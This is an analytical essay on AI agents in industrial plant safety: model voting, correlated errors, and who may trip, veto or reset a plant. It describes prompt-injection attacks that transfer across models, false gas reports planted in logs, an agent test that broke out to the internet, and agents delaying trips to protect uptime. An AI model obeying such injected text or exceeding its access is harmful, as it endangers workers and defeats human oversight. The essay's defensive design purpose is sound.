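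A majority can even do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model gave the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. The comparison favours the single model a little, because the researchers could identify the best one only after marking the answers, whereas a plant owner has to choose before the emergency.

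Voting then protects against choosing a poor model. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that read official web pages and listed the hazards of a chemical. On chemicals with several hazards, the best model made no errors in 70 attempts, the middle one made 7 in 69 and the worst made 30 in 70. A 2oo3 vote made one error in 70, which was far better than the worst model but no better than the best. The test included only seven such chemicals, each tried about ten times, so the results could differ for other chemicals.

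The strongest evidence that voting can help despite correlated errors comes from software. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed together much more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Out of a million test inputs, 429 made two or more programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

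Even so, majority votes of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, and 68 per cent of the possible trios never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one. By Ye's formula, the trios performed as if about a third of the failures had a common cause, far more than the 5 per cent assumed for the transmitters. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification from which all the programs were written.

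Using different models reduces the overlap in their errors but doesn't remove it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to two models' answers. Among the fifth of pairs that differed most, the number of shared wrong answers beyond chance was about half that among the fifth that differed least. A model's brand is therefore a poor guide to whether it will add an independent vote, and owners should measure the overlap on their own tasks.

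### Messages that fool several models

Attackers can defeat the vote with one message that misleads two of the three models, even if those models don't make the same mistakes unprompted. They can test messages in advance.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested successful attacks from a public competition on other models. The 44 attacks that beat the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked on the others between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. Attacks that beat the weaker models rarely worked on the stronger ones. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same pattern. Attacks that beat GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 per cent for attacks that beat the weaker DeepSeek-R1.

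This weakens a 2oo3 vote. If a message has worked on the strongest of three models and has an independent 44 per cent chance of working on each of the other two, the attacker has a 69 per cent chance of getting the second vote. At 81 per cent each, that chance rises to 96 per cent. In practice the attacker would do somewhat worse, because attacks often failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model they had beaten.

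The results are compatible with *NRT-Bench*, where failures were close to independent. *NRT-Bench* used a fixed collection of attacks that nobody had selected for beating a strong model. An attacker who knows that the plant uses a vote would select attacks that do.

Some attacks transfer mostly within one family of models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested text automatically optimised against a small Qwen model. The text worked on a larger Qwen model 25 to 36 per cent of the time, but less than 2 per cent of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using models from different companies is therefore a good defence against text tuned to the internals of one model, but a weaker one against persuasive messages, which seem to exploit something most models have in common.

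Using different models does not protect against false evidence. If the contractor falsely reports a gas smell, three excellent models may all treat the report as true and vote for a shutdown.

### What has to differ between the voters

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes scoring a vote's protection by the smallest number of upstream faults that could reach enough voters to decide the outcome. If three different models read the same corrupted data, the score is one. If three copies of the same model read separate data, a 2oo3 vote scores two, as long as the model itself isn't the fault. The paper also proves that adding voters without raising the number of votes required never improves the score, since a fourth voter gives an attacker another way to get two votes.

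The method covers only the shared causes that designers know about, and discovering another can only lower the score. It still gives a sensible order of priorities, with separate data sources ahead of different models. If each voter reads a separate source, an attacker who can write to only one source can directly fool only one voter, even if all three use the same model. If the models differ but read the same data, the defence fails when the attacker finds a message that fools two of them.

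The owner of the example plant should therefore start by giving each agent a different source of information. If all three agents read the same maintenance log, the contractor can use it to control all three votes. One agent could rely on a pressure transmitter, another on a gas detector and the third on reports from staff. The voting rule should count these sources rather than the messages, since a model may treat two different warnings from one attacker as corroboration.

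The evidence behind the three votes can be too different, because voters that monitor different hazards can outvote the only one that has detected the danger. A small leak might set off the gas detector without changing the pressure or producing a smell that anyone notices. Shutdown would then get one vote out of three, and the plant would keep running. Each voter needs separate evidence about the same hazard, for example from three gas detectors near the reactor, ideally of different types. A hazard that only one source can detect shouldn't be subject to a 2oo3 vote.

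The detectors also need separate data paths. If all three send their readings through one gateway, an intruder who controls it can alter or block all three readings. Separate wiring costs more, but without it the extra detectors protect mainly against a detector breaking down.

Voters should come from different model families, and the owner should test them together on simulated emergencies and attacks, counting how often two are wrong at once. The owner should check the voters' instructions just as carefully, because if all three work from one ambiguous description of what counts as an emergency, they may misread it in the same way, as Ron and colleagues' programs did.

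Credentials are easy to overlook as a common cause of failure because they play no part in how an agent decides its vote. If one administrator's account can change the instructions of all three agents, whoever steals its password controls the vote. Each agent needs its own account, with no permission to act for another, and no single login should be able to alter more than one agent. Staff should also update one agent at a time, because a faulty update installed on all three at once can make them fail together.

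The votes also have to be counted, usually by a single component. Tunctürk and colleagues show that adding agents can't make a system more reliable than the component that combines their answers. In their chemical example, a counter that failed on 5 per cent of demands would largely erase the vote's advantage over the middle model. Likewise, if an intruder has a 5 per cent chance of taking over the counter, that adds more risk than the 2.8 per cent chance of fooling two of three independent voters. The counter should be a simple program, not another language model, and should run on isolated equipment that none of the voters can change.

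## Whether an AI agent should be allowed to trip a plant

Voting and separate data sources limit what one deceived agent can do, but the owner must still decide whether an agent should be able to stop the plant at all. The argument for allowing it has four premises: the agent notices hazards that no fixed sensor covers, it acts faster than a person, a needless stop does far less harm than an accident, and outsiders cannot manipulate the agent's judgement.

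### Testing the argument

AI tools find some problems early. In pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, an assistant from the control-system maker Honeywell gave warnings an average of five to ten minutes before the usual alarms, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology*. The figure is Honeywell's own and comes without a count of false warnings. A newer Honeywell agent looks for sensors that have frozen or drifted but still show a plausible value, so no ordinary alarm sounds. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) calls these "hidden anomalies".

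Both tools use the plant's existing sensors. They mostly give earlier notice of hazards that the SIS already covers, where an extra trigger adds little. For a hazard with no sensor, such as a leak that workers can smell, the agent must rely on reports, which outsiders can forge. A worker who smells gas can also press a stop button without the agent. The agent helps when people report a smell but don't press the button, or when several weak reports are alarming only when read together.

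Agents read faster than people. Colin Hams, who manages the new product at Honeywell, told a users' conference that operators can actively follow only three to five items during an abnormal event. But speed matters less than it seems. If the agent gives ten minutes' warning, an operator has time to check it. If the pressure becomes dangerous within seconds, a language model may be too slow and the SIS has to act. Trip authority helps with hazards that develop over a minute or two, have no dedicated sensor, and arise when the operator is too busy to respond. These hazards are probably a small part of what a plant has to guard against.

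The premise about cost is true of a single stop, but an attacker who finds a way to deceive the agent can cause many. Each stop may also be more expensive than assumed here, since Hams puts an unplanned outage at more than $2 million, four times the figure used for a trip. At that cost, the threshold for tripping the example plant rises from 1 to about 4 per cent for an unprotected hazard, and from 50 to about 80 per cent where an SIS covers it.

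The weakest premise is that outsiders cannot steer the agent. The robot and life-support experiments showed that they can, though GPT-6 switched off life support in only about 3 per cent of episodes even when its instructions told it to trust the messages. The life-support test used a different kind of deception, but as an illustration, suppose that false reports of danger worked on the plant's agent equally often. On a hazard that the SIS covers, one forced trip in ten years cancels the value of a perfect extra trigger, and an attacker would need only about three attempts a year to force one. On an uncovered hazard, cancelling that value would take about 330 attempts a year, or nearly one a day, which anyone with access to the maintenance log could manage.

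Supporters of letting agents trip a plant can reply that people also make mistakes and are easy to fool. A caller can impersonate the shift manager, operators miss perhaps one demand in ten, and the staff at La Porte explained away real alarms. An agent that makes mistakes may still do better than a tired operator.

This is a good argument against keeping agents out of the control room altogether. It is a weaker argument for letting them trip the plant, because the owner can have an agent recommend a trip and leave the decision to the operator. The benefit of trip authority is therefore only what it adds beyond a recommendation.

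Suppose a hazard the SIS doesn't cover would cost $5 million a year if nobody responded, and the agent would notice half of the emergencies it causes. The agent's warnings are then worth up to $2.5 million a year. If the operator wrongly dismisses one warning in ten, the plant loses $250,000 a year. Letting the agent trip the plant itself would recover that $250,000, but one forced trip every two years, at $500,000 each, would cancel the gain. If the SIS covers the hazard with a PFD of 0.01, the gain falls to $2,500 a year, and one forced trip in 200 years cancels it.

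The case for trip authority is much stronger at a remote, lightly staffed site than at a plant with an operator always on duty. If half of the agent's recommendations went unanswered because the control room was often empty, trip authority would be worth about $1.25 million a year on the uncovered hazard. It would then take two or three forced trips a year to cancel that gain.

### Official guidance

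The most direct official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies. Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes.

The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. They add that humans are ultimately responsible for safety, and that owners should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.

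Where AI does change how equipment runs, problems can escalate before the operators notice. The agencies therefore want a person to be required to intervene when, for example, a reading crosses a safety threshold or an independent sensor conflicts with the AI's output. They also want any process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be to trigger that return. Staff need to keep the skills to run the plant without AI, and CISA suggests training them to check its output against other instruments and their own senses.

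The agencies' advice doesn't distinguish between AI that replaces existing protection and an agent that can only add trips, which arguably leaves the SIS unchanged. They list false alarms from AI as a risk because these can cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents, and they tell owners to compare the number of false positives with the base rate of true ones. For a rare emergency, that comparison is unfavourable even to an accurate agent.

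Their advice on networks also makes it harder in practice to let an agent trip a plant. They prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to it. An agent outside that network can message the operator but cannot control a valve. Letting it trip the plant would require opening an inbound path, which an intruder could also try to use.

The guidance is voluntary, and later official advice is similar. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent should take no high-impact action without human approval, and the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need it. The agencies recommend that several agents agree before a moderate-stakes action is taken,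 and that a person also approve any high-stakes action.

A trip that costs $0.5 million is surely a high-impact action, so under this advice even three agents voting together could not order one without a person's approval. But the agencies wrote for organisations of every kind and did not discuss emergencies in which waiting for approval could kill people. That gives an owner a serious argument for departing from the advice, provided that a conventional safety function can't handle the emergency instead.

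In July 2026, a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the call for approval points and said that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance mature. The notice responded to a test in which OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards for the test, but an owner still can't assume that an agent will stay away from the SIS just because its list of tools has no SIS command. The separation between the agent and the SIS has to hold even when the agent is trying to get through. In August, another notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and have a person approve what they do.

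ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) treats AI inside a safety function separately from conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. The example plant has the second arrangement. Letting the agent trip the plant would move the design towards the first, where engineers have less experience to draw on.

### What agents do in plants in 2026

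Public accounts from 2026 describe AI agents that advise operators and some that change settings, but none with authority to trip a plant. These accounts come mostly from vendors and the trade press, so a plant could have given an agent that authority without publicizing it.

In July 2026, Emerson announced five agents for power and water plants (Emerson, 2026). One diagnoses why a steam turbine's start-up has stalled and recommends a correction. Another ranks alarms when hundreds sound at once. The agents act only with human approval. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* describes a similar product for chemical plants, which detects anomalies before conventional alarms do and helps staff resolve them.

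Honeywell's new platform can also act on its own in some cases, such as replacing the value from a drifted sensor with a calculated one. It runs on separate hardware from the core control system and has no internet connection. A small language model turns the plant's written procedures into instructions ahead of time, and the plant's experts verify every response before operators can use it. Hams said the company doesn't generate responses during operation because AI can be wrong.

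Verifying responses in advance is a strong defence against planted text, because an attacker can at most make the system choose the wrong response from an approved list. It also means that the agent can't improvise in a situation nobody foresaw, and that ability was a large part of the case for using an agent.

Honeywell tested its AI control-room platform in a live trial at a petrochemical site in Abu Dhabi (Mahajan, 2026, *Honeywell Launches AI Platform for Autonomous Control Room Operations at Borouge Facility*). Yokogawa, another control-system maker, has deployed agents at a Saudi gas plant to save steam, power and chemicals, according to Control Global's *Setting up for agentic AI*. The same article describes the process industries as holding back and experimenting in non-critical settings.

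Replacing a sensor's reading with a calculated value can be more dangerous than tripping a plant, although it looks much more modest. If the odd reading was genuine, the calculated value hides a real hazard from the control system and the operator. The SIS would still respond, since it has its own measurement. If the agent could replace that measurement as well, it could in effect veto the trip.

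Vendors sell these products partly as a way to avoid shutdowns, which may affect how readily an agent calls for one. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent told to maximise a computer system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. An agent rewarded for keeping a reactor running could likewise learn to delay recommending a trip.

### Four levels of access

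The owner could let the agent recommend trips, make small reversible changes, cast one vote among several, or trip the plant alone. The table shows the worst possible outcome of each choice, based on the example plant's figures, first if an attacker fully controls what the agent believes and then if the agent says nothing during an emergency.

| What the agent may do | If it is fully deceived | If it is silent |
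|---|---|---|
| Recommend a trip | Operators waste time and may be talked into a needless trip | Staff lose a warning, but the other protection is unchanged |
| Make small, reversible changes | The plant loses output, and a series of changes may push it into a trip | Staff lose an early correction and may face a trip they could have avoided |
| Cast one vote in a 2oo3 SIS | Either of the other two channels can complete a trip | Both other channels must work, and the PFD rises from 0.0043 to 0.066 |
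| Trip the plant alone | Each restart may end in another $0.5 million trip | The plant misses emergencies that only the agent would have noticed |

Letting the agent only recommend a trip is the safest choice, but operators can come to rely on the agent. CISA warns that they may miss critical safety information if the AI misses it. Suppose an operator working alone misses one demand in ten, but pays less attention once the agent is installed and misses two in ten. If the agent independently notices half of the demands, the two together still miss one in ten, so the agent hasn't improved protection. If an attacker silences the agent, the plant is left with an operator who misses two demands in ten, twice as many as before the agent was installed.

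Small changes are useful when they give the operator more time. Lowering the temperature target by a few degrees causes little disruption, and the operator can reverse it. Limits on such changes have to apply to the total as well as to each step, because a series of permitted adjustments drained a vessel and tripped the plant in Alhazmi's simulation.

Giving the agent a vote is the only one of the four choices in which its silence weakens the existing protection. If the agent replaces one of three pressure transmitters, its silence makes a missed trip about 15 times as likely. The owner should therefore never give an agent a place in the SIS's own vote. A separate rule outside the SIS can let the agent and one other source stop the plant together. This avoids the problem because the SIS doesn't depend on that rule.

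An agent that can trip the plant alone does not weaken the SIS either, and if it fails to act, it does no more harm than an agent that only recommends trips and fails to recommend one. The objection is the number of trips an attacker could force through it.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Several safeguards could reduce the number of forced trips. Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce them, because anyone who can persuade an agent to trip the plant can also persuade it to ignore its own rules.

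The owner might require a trusted measurement before the agent can act. If the measurement alone is enough to justify a trip, engineers should connect it directly to the SIS. The agent is useful when the measurement is too weak to act on by itself. For example, suppose a gas detector reads slightly above normal ten times a year, for an hour each time, for harmless reasons. Tripping on every such rise would cost $5 million a year. If the plant trips only when someone reports a smell during a rise, an attacker who files one false report a day at random times would force a trip about once every two and a half years.

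An attacker who can see the detector's readings could wait for them to rise and force ten trips a year. An attacker with access to the site might raise the reading by releasing a little gas beside the detector. The rule also gives no protection against hazards that nothing measures, which were the best reason for involving the agent.

A separate, authenticated channel for orders would stop the agent from treating text in a log as a command. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends cryptographic signatures on commands, which prove who sent them and that nobody has altered them. Signatures stop a stranger from posing as the shift manager, unless the stranger has stolen the manager's credentials. They don't stop a false report of a gas smell, because the report contains no order. Signing the report would prove that the contractor wrote it, which may deter the contractor from lying, but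 it wouldn't prove that there is any gas.

With graded actions, the agent needs stronger evidence for a larger step. It might lower the temperature target after one report, ask for a reduced feed after two, and recommend a full trip only when an instrument reading confirms the reports. Attackers who can supply one report can usually supply two, so the larger steps have to require evidence from independent sources. A small step can also be the wrong response to a serious emergency, because if it makes the readings look better for a few minutes, the operator may wait too long to trip the plant.

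Limiting the number of trips an agent may cause limits the damage an attacker can do through it. If the agent loses the right to trip the plant after one trip, until staff have investigated, the attacker can't use it to cause repeated trips. But the attacker can use up the allowance before a real emergency, or before creating one. If the agent could then neither trip the plant nor recommend a trip for the uncovered hazard, the plant would lose protection worth up to $2.5 million a year. If it could still recommend trips, the plant would lose only about $250,000 a year. The limit should therefore reduce the agent to recommending trips, and should never restrict the SIS or the people at the stop buttons.

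Another option is to delay the trip so that a person can veto it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) includes a version of this for AI training. The company expects staff who receive a top-priority alert to pause the activity unless they conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A reactor with rising pressure can't wait that long, but a two-minute delay would fit within the warning time that Honeywell reports.

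If the agent's trip is delayed so that an operator can veto it, the plant still stops when nobody answers, which a plain recommendation cannot ensure. An attacker can exploit this by acting when the operator is away or busy, or by sending so many alarms that some go unanswered. If the agent receives one false report a day and is deceived by 3 per cent of them, it would call for about 11 needless trips a year. An operator who vetoed nine in ten of these would let through about one, at a cost of more than $0.5 million, and after so many false calls may also veto a real one. Trip authority gains at most $250,000 a year at a plant with an operator on duty, so it would not pay for itself there even with the delay.

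At least one real system has made whoever triggers a shutdown forfeit a deposit. MakerDAO, a lending system on the Ethereum blockchain that is now called Sky, let holders of its MKR token shut it down by depositing enough of their tokens in a contract. According to Sky's *Emergency Shutdown*, they lost the tokens permanently whether or not the shutdown succeeded, though the other holders could vote to compensate them. The shutdown was a defence against hostile control of the system or a critical software bug. But the deposits were visible, so whoever controlled the system could see a shutdown coming and disable the contract first.

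The scheme is no longer in use. Sky (2025) put to a vote a proposal to disable it by setting the required deposit to infinity. ChainSecurity's *Sky ChiefMigration Audit* confirms that the upgrade code did so, and Sky now marks the scheme as deprecated.

A deposit would work badly for an AI agent because the plant's owner or the agent's vendor would pay it, not the attacker. A vendor that lost $0.5 million for every false trip and nothing for a missed emergency would do best to sell an agent that never trips the plant. To make the vendor aim for the 1 per cent threshold, the owner would also have to charge it about $50 million for each missed accident, which few vendors are likely to accept.

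The last safeguard is to give control of the reset to someone other than the agent. This keeps a deceived agent from restarting the plant during a real emergency and gives a person the chance to find the cause before the next trip, though it doesn't prevent the first forced trip. The Australian Signals Directorate includes system resets among the actions that need a human checkpoint. But if the shift manager who holds the reset reads only the agent's summary, an attacker who deceived the agent can influence the restart too. The manager needs to see the original readings and have enough time to study them, even though the plant loses money while it is shut down.

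### Who should hold each right in the example plant

Because the example plant has an operator on duty and an SIS that covers high pressure, the agent should be able to recommend a trip and make small changes, but not trip the plant itself.

| Who | Recommend | Trigger | Veto | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | Not needed | Trips on its own measurements | None | Blocks a restart until the pressure is low enough |
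| Anyone on site | Yes | By pressing a stop button | None | None |
| Operator | Yes | Yes | Can reject the agent's advice and reverse its changes | Can request one |
| Shift manager | Yes | Yes | Can approve a short bypass of one safety function | Approves it after checking the cause |
| AI agent | Yes | Small changes within fixed limits | None | None |

The SIS keeps its own trip, and no agent can block or reset it. The agent therefore gets no account on the SIS or the workstation engineers use to program it, and no way to change the measurements the SIS reads. Processing Magazine's *Silent failure* (2026) warns that weak cyber security can prevent a safety function from acting on demand. IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment of the SIS since 2016, but companies commonly leave it to the IT department. Safety engineers should repeat that assessment before they install an agent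 near the SIS.

Anyone on site, including a contractor who smells gas, can press a stop button, because a mistaken press costs money but leaves the plant in its safe state. Off-site staff need a verified device to send a stop command.

The operator can trip the plant at any time but can't overrule the SIS or a stop button. Bypassing a safety function also needs the shift manager's approval and should end automatically after an hour, because the expected harm from such a short bypass is small.

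The agent can recommend a trip on any evidence, including the maintenance log, but it has to show the operator the original entry and who wrote it. If the operator doesn't respond within a minute, the recommendation goes to the shift manager and sounds an alarm near the equipment, where people can press a trip button. This provides some of the benefit of letting the agent trip the plant without giving remote attackers a way to stop it.

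The agent can slightly lower the temperature target or reduce the feed, up to a set total for each shift. Beyond that total, it needs the operator's approval. Its requests go through the ordinary control system under its own identity, so that the records distinguish its actions from those of staff. If the agent fails or behaves oddly, the operator can disconnect it and the control system keeps running.

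The operator requests a restart, and the shift manager approves it at the plant after looking at the original readings. If nobody can explain the trip, the manager also has the safety controllers checked for tampering, in case of an intrusion like Triton. The agent can gather records for the manager but can't approve anything.

These arrangements leave a gap wherever only the agent would notice a hazard. The owner should use the agent's warnings to find such hazards and then install detectors for them, connected to the SIS. Unlike an agent, a gas detector can't be persuaded to trip the plant. A new safety function with a PFD of 0.01 would reduce the expected loss from $5 million to $50,000 a year.

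A site whose control room is often empty might reasonably give its agent more authority. The agent could start an orderly shutdown if an instrument supports the warning and nobody vetoes the shutdown within two minutes. It would then lose that right until staff have investigated. This would depart from the official advice on prior approval, so the owner should be able to explain why a detector or a remote operator would not be enough.

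Before granting that right, the owner could run the agent with its shutdown command disconnected and record every trip it would have ordered. If it ordered no needless trips in 30 years, such as one year at each of 30 similar plants, the owner could be about 95 per cent confident that ordinary errors would cause less than one needless trip in ten years. Only about three real emergencies would occur in that time, too few to measure how many the agent misses. The owner would also learn little about how well the agent resists deliberate deception, and would have to hire people to try to deceive it, letting them adapt their messages until they succeeded or ran out of ideas.
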